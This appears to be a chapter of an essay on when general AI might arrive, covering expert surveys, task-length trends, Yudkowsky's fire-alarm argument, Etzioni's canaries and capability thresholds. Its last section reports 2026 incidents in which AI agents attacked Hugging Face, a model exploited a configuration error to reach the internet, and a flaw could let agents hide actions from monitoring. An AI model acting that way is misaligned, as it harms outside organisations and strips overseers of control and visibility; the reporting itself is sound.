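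The physicist Leo Szilard recalled that early in 1939 Enrico Fermi, who later led the Chicago team, called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". When a colleague asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent. The colleague replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. People often leave out the ten per cent when they retell this story, but someone who gives an event a one-in-ten chance hasn't made an error if it happens.

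These stories show that experts can be badly wrong in either direction, even about something they are about to build. They can't show which error is more common, because people repeat forecasts that failed and forget the rest. For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Most commonly, forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after they made the prediction. Experts contradicted one another widely, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like old predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also found no support for the popular theory that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

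This is good evidence against trusting any single expert's date, including a distant one. It is weaker evidence about what experts as a group believed, because it covers only predictions that people chose to publish, and a researcher who thinks AI is three centuries away has little reason to publish a prediction.

### A constant chance each year

Forecasters who have said "about twenty years" for decades sound ridiculous, but it's possible to give that answer every year and be right every time. Suppose the chance that general AI arrives is 5% in each year, whatever has happened before. Let E be the expected wait in years. One year passes in any case, and with probability 0.95 general AI has not arrived by the end of it and the wait starts afresh. So

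E = 1 + 0.95 × E

which gives E = 20. The same calculation holds a year later, and ten years later, right up to the year of arrival. Someone who gives the expected wait will say twenty years shortly before the event, just as they did at the beginning.

If general AI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, the chance that it arrives within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Within fourteen years, the chance is slightly over half. The average wait is longer, at twenty years, because it takes into account a small chance of very long waits.

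Suppose a safety programme takes ten years, and a minister puts it off because general AI is "twenty years away on average". The average is correct, but even if the programme began at once, general AI would have a 40% chance of arriving before it finished. The minister also cannot plan to begin once the average falls to ten years, because on these assumptions it never falls.

The example also gives sceptics a legitimate argument. If the chance had been 5% in every year since 1965, the probability of sixty years without general AI would have been 0.95⁶⁰, which is under 5%. Those sixty years without it were therefore evidence that the yearly chance had been below 5%. But the chance can rise above its past level as researchers find better methods and spend more on computing. To judge whether it has risen, we need to know how forecasts have changed in response to events.

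### What AI researchers have predicted

Surveys avoid one fault of the published predictions because they ask people who had not volunteered an answer. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The survey asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a lower bar than HLMI.

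AI Impacts has run the longest series of such surveys, beginning in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and drew 352 replies. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The headline year is when the averaged curve reaches 50%.

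The year when the respondents' average probability reaches 50% is the median of the combined forecast. People often call it the median respondent's answer, which can be quite different. If half the respondents were certain of 2030 and the other half certain of 2100, the average would stay at 50% for the seventy years in between.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the next two surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth, which researchers answered in December 2024. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the fourth survey's main results and dates its publication to September 2026.

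| Answers given | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI (all tasks) | Even odds that machines could do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

None of these results suggests that the field shared Ng's timeline of hundreds or thousands of years. In 2016, when he was still comparing fears of killer robots to fears of overpopulation on Mars, the combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50% chance within 45.

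The forecast date for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed in the first six years. A separate survey in late 2019, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also found a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. Researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019 gave a later date the second time, 2076 instead of 2062, though the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the forecast moved thirteen years earlier. It moved another five years earlier in the fourth survey.

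Under the constant-chance forecast, the expected date moves one year later for every year that passes without general AI. Researchers' expected date instead moved earlier, although HLMI had not arrived, and their expected wait fell from 45 years to about 18. The progress they saw in AI more than offset the effect of the passing time.

The shape of the combined forecast also matters for premise 2. In October 2023 it gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance within 24 years would mean about 2.8% a year and 11% within four years. The field's combined forecast therefore had roughly the shape of the example above, with a median date decades away and an appreciable chance of early arrival, although each respondent may have had a quite different story in mind.

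The samples have known weaknesses. In 2016 Grace and colleagues did not mention the subject in their invitation, and they compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents, finding only small differences in seniority, citations and country of origin. Response rates have since fallen. According to Portfolio, only about 10% of those invited in 2024 replied, and the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws names. More answers from these researchers might have made the forecast date earlier, since the heads of their companies expect much faster progress than the typical expert does.

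Some evidence points the other way. The surveys also ask when AI will manage particular tasks, and Grace and colleagues could compare the forecasts for 18 of these with forecasts from 2016. By 2022 and 2023, researchers had moved their forecasts for 15 of the 18 to later dates, but they had not done the same for HLMI. Either they had been too optimistic about those tasks while seeing more progress elsewhere, or their task forecasts have little to do with their HLMI forecasts.

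### All tasks or all occupations

The forecasts in the last two columns of the table should be much closer together. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. But in 2016, researchers asked about tasks gave a 50% chance that machines could do them all within 45 years, while those asked about occupations gave a 50% chance within 122 years. This gap of 77 years (75 in a later recalculation) grew to 104 in 2022 and had shrunk to 56 by the end of 2024.

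Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations also had to answer other questions first, whereas those asked about tasks did not. They had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated and date that too. Someone who has just given a late date for the hardest job they can think of will naturally give at least as late a date for all jobs together.

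The 2016 survey contains an even more direct contradiction. Respondents who had studied in North America expected machines to outperform people at all tasks in 74 years, but to be able to do an AI researcher's job only in about 124. For respondents who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109 years. These forecasts conflict because AI research itself consists of tasks. The respondents do this research for a living, so ignorance of the job can't explain the conflict. Many had probably never worked out a view that applied to both questions, and formed their answers in response to the wording.

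A subtler change in the question also affects forecasts. Half the respondents had to name the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a given chance of existing, and the others had to give the chance that it would exist by a given year. The two formats should give the same forecast, but in 2023 the date for a 50% chance was 17 years away among respondents who named years and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities.

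The date in any survey forecast is therefore very uncertain, since rewording the question can move it more than eight years of research did. The direction of change is more trustworthy, because the wording stays the same from one survey to the next, and both dates have moved closer since 2022. Even the version of the question that produces the furthest-off dates does not support premise 2 very well. In 2023, the forecast from that version was a 10% chance that machines could do all occupations by 2037.

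### Other recent forecasts

The AI Impacts answers from December 2024 are almost two years old. Several groups have made forecasts since then, but for different events.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate records on general questions. Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives a median arrival year for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. To count as AGI, a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. A typical expert's unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about half of 80%, or 40%.

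That 80% is the chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists, which is slightly different from the chance that it does. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected an earlier report that had confused similar quantities by presenting 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say the state of AI most closely resembled the rapid scenario. An expert can make that prediction while thinking the scenario itself is much less or much more likely than 23%. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

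Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, expect AGI much sooner. In late July 2026, their combined estimate was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The easier question requires one system that can pass a conversation test and school mathematics and reading tests, and play an old video game. The harder one adds programming, expert-level questions and the assembly of a complicated model car. Neither requires a machine to do most people's jobs. When the harder question opened in 2020, forecasters placed the date decades later than they do now.

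The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also expects AGI soon. Eli Lifland, one of its members, at one point had a median AGI date of around 2031, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* In an April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project based its forecasts partly on the length of tasks AI can complete, which it thought was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

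In the newest and smallest poll, described in Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in early October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% said that AGI already exists, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. These percentages are rough at best, because there were few respondents and there is no sign that they are typical. More than half said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, while two thirds said that it exists or will within five years, so at least 18% must hold both views. Ng, LeCun and Kriuk may be right that new ideas are necessary, but some researchers evidently expect those ideas soon.

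These forecasts range from "already" to 2098, and much of the spread comes from different definitions of general AI. A system could pass the Metaculus tests in 2032 and machines could become able to do every job in 2098, so the two forecasts are compatible. Preparation should be timed to the specific ability it concerns. For example, a law on automated hacking is needed by the time AI can hack, even if robots can't yet tend bar.

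### Extending the trend in task length

Some forecasters prefer extrapolating from a measurement to asking people for dates. The best-known measurement comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do each one. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. A horizon of one hour means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may finish them in minutes.

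METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about twelve hours. The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, about every 131 days since 2023, and about every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter horizon, the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time.

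METR gives Claude Mythos Preview, a model tested in March 2026, a horizon of "at least 16 hours". Seven doublings from 16 hours make 2,048 hours, about a year of full-time work. If each doubling takes 89 days, the trend reaches that length around the end of 2027. If each takes four months, it does so in July 2028, and if each takes seven months, in April 2030. Even this large disagreement about the pace changes the date by little more than two years, because the calculation needs only seven doublings.

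METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Few of the tasks are that long, so when a model succeeds at nearly all of them, METR has little data for estimating the task length at which the model's success rate falls to half. If only five tasks were long enough to be informative, one lucky success would change the measured rate on them by 20 percentage points. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. That is at most about a third of a doubling, so it hardly affects the dates above. The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem, because it means this measure can't show whether the trend has continued since the spring.

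The horizon's other weakness is that METR measures it on self-contained tasks with checkable results, whereas most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and months of accumulated context. A success rate of 50% is also of limited use to an employer. If a project needs ten such tasks and all must succeed, a model that completes each half the time will finish the project about once in a thousand attempts unless someone catches its mistakes. A horizon of one year would therefore fall well short of HLMI. It would still be enough to change how companies do research and write software, and it would make a forecast of "hundreds of years" very hard to defend.

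### Is this a disagreement about AI?

Extending METR's curve assumes that fast growth will continue. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that such general assumptions about how technology changes explain most of the disagreement over AGI, and that technical knowledge of AI explains much less of it than the public supposes. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who think that continued development of AI will profoundly alter society, and sceptics, who doubt that it can or will. In each camp, people who hold the strong version of the view are confident in their principles, while those who hold the weak version reason with probabilities and models.

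"When Is It Timely to Discuss General-Purpose AI?" says that everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, openly or by assumption, and that science can't prove any of the answers. The first is whether intelligence without biology is possible, and whether we could recognise it. The second is how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology. The third is whether innovation will accelerate, keep a steady pace or stagnate, which the paper frames as a race between bottlenecks and the new ideas that overcome them. Progress speeds up if ideas come faster than bottlenecks, and slows if bottlenecks come faster.

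Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis disagree about whether technological progress will continue exponentially. Kurzweil grants that each technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then leveling off, but he argues that a new technology takes over each time, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Modis thinks that overall progress also follows an S-curve, and that Kurzweil has mistaken its steep middle for endless acceleration. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so past data can fit both views, and no fact about computer chips will settle the dispute while growth lasts.

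Extrapolating growth and fitting S-curves have both produced poor forecasts. Early in the twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from growth in coal mining and concluded that technological progress would become practically vertical by 2025. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini note that about 92% of Americans now use it.

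In 2016, neither seniority nor citation count predicted when a researcher expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but the region where they had studied made a difference of 44 years. If technical expertise decided the question, the most accomplished researchers would probably give different answers from the rest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later compared forecasts for 2025 with what happened. People who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than people who expected it sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Forecasters can evidently agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what follows from the scores.

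Fisher and Severini go too far, however, when they say these disagreements are not mainly about the technology. Forecast dates moved thirteen years closer between 2022 and 2023, after researchers had seen new systems. It is unlikely that thousands of them changed their philosophy of history in sixteen months. Publicity may also have swayed some of them, but that publicity was still news about AI. Several of the sceptical arguments that Fisher and Severini describe are technical too. Researchers can test whether models deteriorate when they train on text that other models produced, and whether a system trained on human examples can surpass the humans who produced them.

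They also overstate what the case for AGI requires, saying that anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon must argue that technology will keep progressing exponentially. AGI is a finite distance away, so steady progress can reach it. If each doubling of METR's horizon took a year from now on, four times as long as the fastest recent estimate, seven doublings would still end in 2033. They cite research by economists suggesting that research productivity halves about every thirteen years, which is a serious reason to expect slower progress per researcher. Overall progress need not slow, however, since companies kept improving chips for decades by adding more researchers.

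Their criticism of surveys has similar limits. They suspect that people who already believe in AGI are more likely to answer questions about it. They reasonably apply this to Müller and Bostrom's poll, in which only 31% of those invited replied and about 68% of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised. But the 2016 AI Impacts survey drew its names from general machine-learning conferences and did not mention AGI in the invitation. Its forecast was still 45 years, much closer to Müller and Bostrom's than to Ng's.

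They argue that belief in early AGI can help bring it about, a point that applies to every forecast in the field. Companies and governments that expect AGI soon will compete to be first, and their spending makes an early date more likely. Wright's doubts about flight could have delayed it only if he had acted on them.

The case for waiting faces the larger difficulty, because premise 2 is itself a long-range forecast, even though Fisher and Severini place the burden of argument on people who expect AGI. The strongest sceptics they describe, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can make meaningful predictions about technology decades ahead, and the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years. If they are right, nobody can justifiably predict that AGI will come by 2035 or rule it out, and the case for waiting depends on ruling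 it out.

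## Would there be a clear sign that it is time?

Someone who accepts that nobody can predict when general AI will arrive may still plan to wait for a sign before preparing. Premise 3 of the case for waiting is that such a sign will come in time. For the plan to work, the sign has to come early enough to leave the full lead time for preparation, and people have to act on it. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on fire alarms, the best-known argument against this premise, starts with whether people would act.

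### The fire-alarm argument

Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out questionnaires in a room as smoke began to enter it. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors told to ignore it. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

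If each of three students had an independent 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would report it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). In the experiment, this happened in only three of eight groups, or 38%. The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each student acts calm while glancing at the others, sees that they look calm too, and concludes that nothing is wrong. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is large, and several variations of the study had convinced Yudkowsky that the effect was real.

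Yudkowsky explains what a fire alarm does by comparing it with smoke coming from under a door. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than the smoke, because most alarms are drills or faults. But an alarm creates common knowledge: everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone else knows, and so on. A person who gets up and leaves will therefore not look foolish. Yudkowsky thinks people who hesitate when they see smoke misread their own feelings. They believe they hesitate because they are unsure whether there is a fire, but if that were the reason, they would hesitate even longer when they heard an alarm.

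Strong evidence that AGI is near could therefore still lead to no action, because every researcher can see other researchers carrying on as usual. Yudkowsky suggests a test of this for people who find a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years too uncertain to act on. He asks them to imagine that everyone else believed the same figure and agreed on what to do about it. If acting would then feel easy, uncertainty about the date was not what stopped them.

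The rest of the essay argues that no sign short of AGI itself will be clear enough to serve as an alarm. When something is invented depends on the people who know most about how to build it, but most experts judge how far off it is by how hard it looks to them. Not knowing how to build something feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty. Wilbur Wright and Fermi both badly misjudged inventions they were about to make themselves, and anyone outside the leading project has even less to go on.

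The difficulty of researchers' daily work is not a reliable sign either. Employers pay them to do whatever is difficult with the current tools, so the work always feels difficult, even as the tools improve. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how old a result in neural networks had to be before one computer science graduate could reproduce it in a week. The most common answer was five years.

He also described a conference panel where well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them for the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One named a robot that unloads a dishwasher and puts the dishes away without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large." A reader has to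 work out what "it" refers to, and the answer changes if "large" becomes "small". Programs were getting 50 to 60% of these right, when guessing would get about half, and the panellist was confident they would not reach 80 or 90% in two years. A few months later, a new method reached about 70%.

Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confidence was not based on a model of progress, since anyone who knows what will be impossible in ten years should find it easy to name something impossible in two. But both of the panel's two-year forecasts seem to have held. By his account, the Winograd forecast covered the period until about the end of 2018, and OpenAI's GPT-2 still scored about 71% on Winograd schemas in February 2019. The researchers could forecast two years ahead when pressed, which gives enough warning for a task that takes two years but much too little for one that takes ten.

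### Could people be trained to respond?

People leave a building when a fire alarm rings partly because they practiced doing so at school. A sign that it is time to discuss AGI might therefore not need to be clear. If a government or professional body chose a sign in advance, even a fairly arbitrary one, and rehearsed what to do when it appeared, people might respond to it as they do to a fire alarm.

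This is a good objection because it accepts the psychology and proposes a remedy, but it doesn't support waiting. Somebody has to prepare before the alarm by choosing the sign, deciding on the response and getting people to practise it. It is also harder to keep people trained for a one-time event than for fires, which are common. Even with fires, some people learn from false alarms to stay in their seats.

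The absence of signs is weak evidence that AGI is not close, though Yudkowsky can also seem to treat it as worthless, since a secret project might be ahead of everything in print. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within two years. If AGI were that close, there would be a 70% chance of visible signs, and if it were not, there would be a 20% chance of similar-looking ones. If the observer looks and finds none, the chance of AGI within two years falls to (0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 14%. That is a real reduction, but the remaining risk would still be too high for an unprepared government to relax.

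A more practical reply is that a sign need not convince everyone. A few companies and governments control the largest training runs, so convincing only them could be enough. They may be easier to convince than the whole research field, but each is also watching the others and has more to lose by acting first than a student does by getting up first.

### Etzioni's four canaries

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, proposed four specific signs in a 2020 article for *MIT Technology Review*. He called them canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

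1. Machines formulate their own learning problems. A teenager who wants independence decides to learn to drive, notices that parking is the weak point, practises it and uses the instructor's comments. In machine learning, people did all of this for the machine.
2. Cars drive themselves at a human level, including in unusual situations, such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street.
3. AI doctors interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues, as well as reading scans.
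4. Machines pass limited versions of the Turing test. Etzioni had told Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa didn't know. He wanted to see "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic".

He left out victories at games, because people had done most of the work of framing each game for the machine. He also left out the full Turing test, because he thought a machine that passed it would already have reached human level. If a canary collapsed, he wrote, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide on red lines that AI must not cross. Until then, he thought, Ng was right about Mars. He saw preparing anyway because the stakes were so high as a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite punishment is reason enough to believe in God.

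Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped found the AI Futures Project, replied within weeks in *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization”* (Kokotajlo, 2020). He accepted most of the canaries as signs but rejected Etzioni's conclusion. A machine that can do a doctor's whole job has to be good at many different things and at combining them, so once it exists, human-level AI is not far away. Kokotajlo asked why anyone would put off preparing until then. He pointed out that Etzioni gave no reason to think the remaining time would be ample, and he thought it was naive to picture the work as off-switches and red lines.

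He also denied that this was Pascal's wager. He argued that the chance of human-level AI arriving soon might be small, but it was far higher than the chance of a car accident on any given day, and people still fasten their seat belts. Writing as COVID-19 began to spread, he compared Etzioni's advice to withholding money from the US Centers for Disease Control until a local epidemic appeared.

The remaining time is ample only if it exceeds the lead time, and Etzioni estimated neither. Good canaries are also hard to find, because a feat that requires nearly all of general intelligence is a reliable sign but leaves little time. One that requires very little of it may come decades ahead, as chess did in 1997, but nobody can tell at the time that it means anything.

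One point in favour of Etzioni's view is that companies would have to solve some safety problems before they could put driverless cars or AI doctors into wide use, so part of the preparation would happen along the way. But those solutions may not carry over to more capable systems, and some benefits of safety research are available only early on. A reader of Kokotajlo's reply observed that safety research can show which of several routes to AGI is the easiest to make safe, which is useful only while researchers can still choose between them.

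### Where the canaries stand in late 2026

AI systems have now passed the limited Turing tests. They had nearly solved the Winograd schemas before Etzioni's article came out. In *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi and colleagues, most of them at Etzioni's institute, reported about 90% accuracy on the original schemas, compared with about 92% for humans according to the discussion under Kokotajlo's reply. Alexa was far behind the research. Since then, people have come to use chatbots routinely for substantive dialogue on rich topics.

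A machine has passed even the full Turing test, at least in a short form. In the 2025 San Diego experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but the conversations lasted five minutes and the researchers had instructed the model to play a particular kind of person. Without that instruction, the figure was 36%. Etzioni would probably want a longer and harder test. Still, he had expected the canaries to fall first and the full test to mark the arrival of human-level AI. Instead, a machine passed this version while people still disputed whether the canaries for driving and medicine had fallen.

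No agreement to act followed. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Davis, Marcus and other researchers accepted that machines had beaten the test but not that the machines had common sense. They may well be right, but their response fits Yudkowsky's prediction that at every milestone people would lower their opinion of the test instead of raising their estimate of the machine.

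Whether human-level driving has arrived depends on what the phrase includes. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the driverless-taxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. That distance is too short to show whether they also cause fewer deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal accidents for every 100 million miles, so average human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one in 56.7 million.

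These are a company's figures about its own product, but the differences are large. However, Etzioni wanted companies to deploy limited driverless cars as soon as they reduced accidents, and said that the canary would fall only with human-level driving in general. Waymo operates in areas it has chosen and mapped beforehand, with staff who can give remote guidance when a car can't handle a situation, whereas a person with a licence can drive a rented car in an unfamiliar country. By Etzioni's own wording, Waymo's cars are progress towards the fall of this canary, but it has not fallen yet.

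AI doctors have done well in tests but have little authority. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025) describes a study in which actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted either Google's AMIE system or a primary-care doctor by text chat. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and its diagnoses were more accurate. But the patients were not ill, nobody had to examine them, and the doctors were not used to working by text. The uses permitted with real patients are narrower. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which Doctronic's software renews certain existing prescriptions. Renewing prescriptions is a small part of a doctor's job, so medicine has not yet given a clear sign either, and a law that reserves the rest of the job for humans could delay that sign until after machines are able to do the work.

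The most important early warning sign of AGI is a machine that can set and solve learning problems, because such a machine can improve AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined projects lasting a few days, but people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that a human had needed to step in on more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours.

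Kirgis and colleagues ran an outside check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Machines can evidently carry out much of a learning project once someone has set it. Their ability to decide which project is worth doing, which is closer to what Etzioni meant, remains in dispute. In 2020 Kokotajlo agreed with him that this canary would probably survive another ten years, even though Kokotajlo was urging people to hurry. Less than seven years later, that forecast is no longer safe.

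None of Etzioni's four signs had a single day on which everyone could see that it had been met. He also hadn't tied any of them to a particular action, so when the first was met, nobody missed a deadline or broke a promise by carrying on.

### Choosing canaries with a map

Etzioni chose his canaries by intuition. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a three-step method for choosing them. Researchers first interview experts to collect milestones on the way to some event. They then bring experts together to draw a causal map, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would make progress on the second possible. Finally, they look for the milestones that many others depend on.

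Suppose progress on ability A would help with B, C and D. A then has three outgoing arrows on the map, so it is a candidate canary. Suppose also that E leads only to F, but F is very important and can't be reached any other way. E is then a bottleneck, so it is a candidate too. In both cases the map, unlike Etzioni's list, gives a reason to expect the ability to be achieved before rapid progress elsewhere.

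Cremer and Whittlestone recommend asking machine-learning researchers about the limitations of the methods they use every day, rather than about the milestones to general AI, which are outside their expertise. They also recommend asking psychologists which human abilities they see machines lacking. Each limitation can then become a milestone. The experts should also include people who know the order in which abilities develop in children and animals.

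They tried the method on HLMI, which they define more loosely than the surveys do, as performance at the level of an average adult on the cognitive abilities that economically relevant tasks require. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts from several disciplines about what held current methods back. The two of them drew a map from the answers and used it to identify three candidates. The first is the ability to represent the elements of a situation separately, so that a system can recombine them. They expected grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation to depend on it. The second is flexible memory, which they expected to make continual learning possible. The third is the ability to work with things that are not visible in a scene, such as somebody's intentions.

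Cremer and Whittlestone call their map far from definitive because they drew it by themselves, without the step meant to gather a group's knowledge. Another difficulty has emerged since then. Language models now write grammatical prose and prove theorems, which according to the map should mean that the canary those abilities depend on has already been reached. But that canary is a property of how a system represents things internally, which an observer can't see in the output. Either the models have such representations, or they gained these abilities without them and the map's arrows are wrong. If it takes a research programme to find out whether a canary has been reached, it is not much use as a warning.

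The two also acknowledge other risks. Publishing a map of what holds AI back could speed up progress by showing people what to work on. The method also assumes that some time will pass between a canary and the development it warns of, and they concede that in some cases progress could be very rapid. Since missing a real warning is worse than investigating a false one, they recommend a low bar for what counts as a canary. They want the warning to go to the public as well as to officials, so that citizens' panels can discuss a technology while there is still time to influence it.

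### Thresholds in place of dates

With a capability threshold, a developer or government sets a level of measured ability in advance and commits to a response if a system reaches it. People don't have to agree on when that will happen or whether the system counts as AGI. Such a threshold is the closest thing in AI to the trained response that Yudkowsky's critics suggested, because managers would be following a written rule rather than panicking.

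OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and the more severe Critical, for several kinds of danger. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model at High must have adequate safeguards before release. At Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, since such a model could do damage before anyone outside OpenAI had used it.

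In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as having High capability in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*). On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and limited the full abilities to a small group of testers.

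The threshold led to action while people still disagreed about whether Astra was AGI. It did not stop the release, but the rules had never required it to. Its main weakness is that OpenAI itself defined the levels that trigger action, ran the tests and judged whether the safeguards were enough.

Thresholds also don't fully replace dates. A threshold determines when a safeguard must be in use, but work on the safeguard has to begin earlier. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months. If the company had waited for High before starting on a protection that takes a year to develop, it would not have been ready when a model reached Critical. Someone still has to allow for lead time and guess how fast abilities will grow.

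### Did the 2026 incidents work as an alarm?

Some people expected that an accident serious enough to make headlines would make the danger common knowledge at once, as no test result could. The events of 2026 came closer to this than anything before them.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

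Many of the people closest to the technology did react. According to the Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), more than 1,300 employees of the leading developers signed an open letter after the July attack, urging the industry to "pace the frontier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September that called for slower gains in capability, and Altman and Musk supported him within days. Yudkowsky had predicted that shortly before AGI, the heads of major AI groups would still be writing articles about how foolish it was to worry, but he was wrong about several of the most important ones.

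OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. Before resuming on 1 October, it tightened security, cut off internet access, had teams of agents try to break out and fixed the flaws they found. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this. If the next warning depends on a developer's own monitoring, a fault like this could prevent anyone from receiving it.

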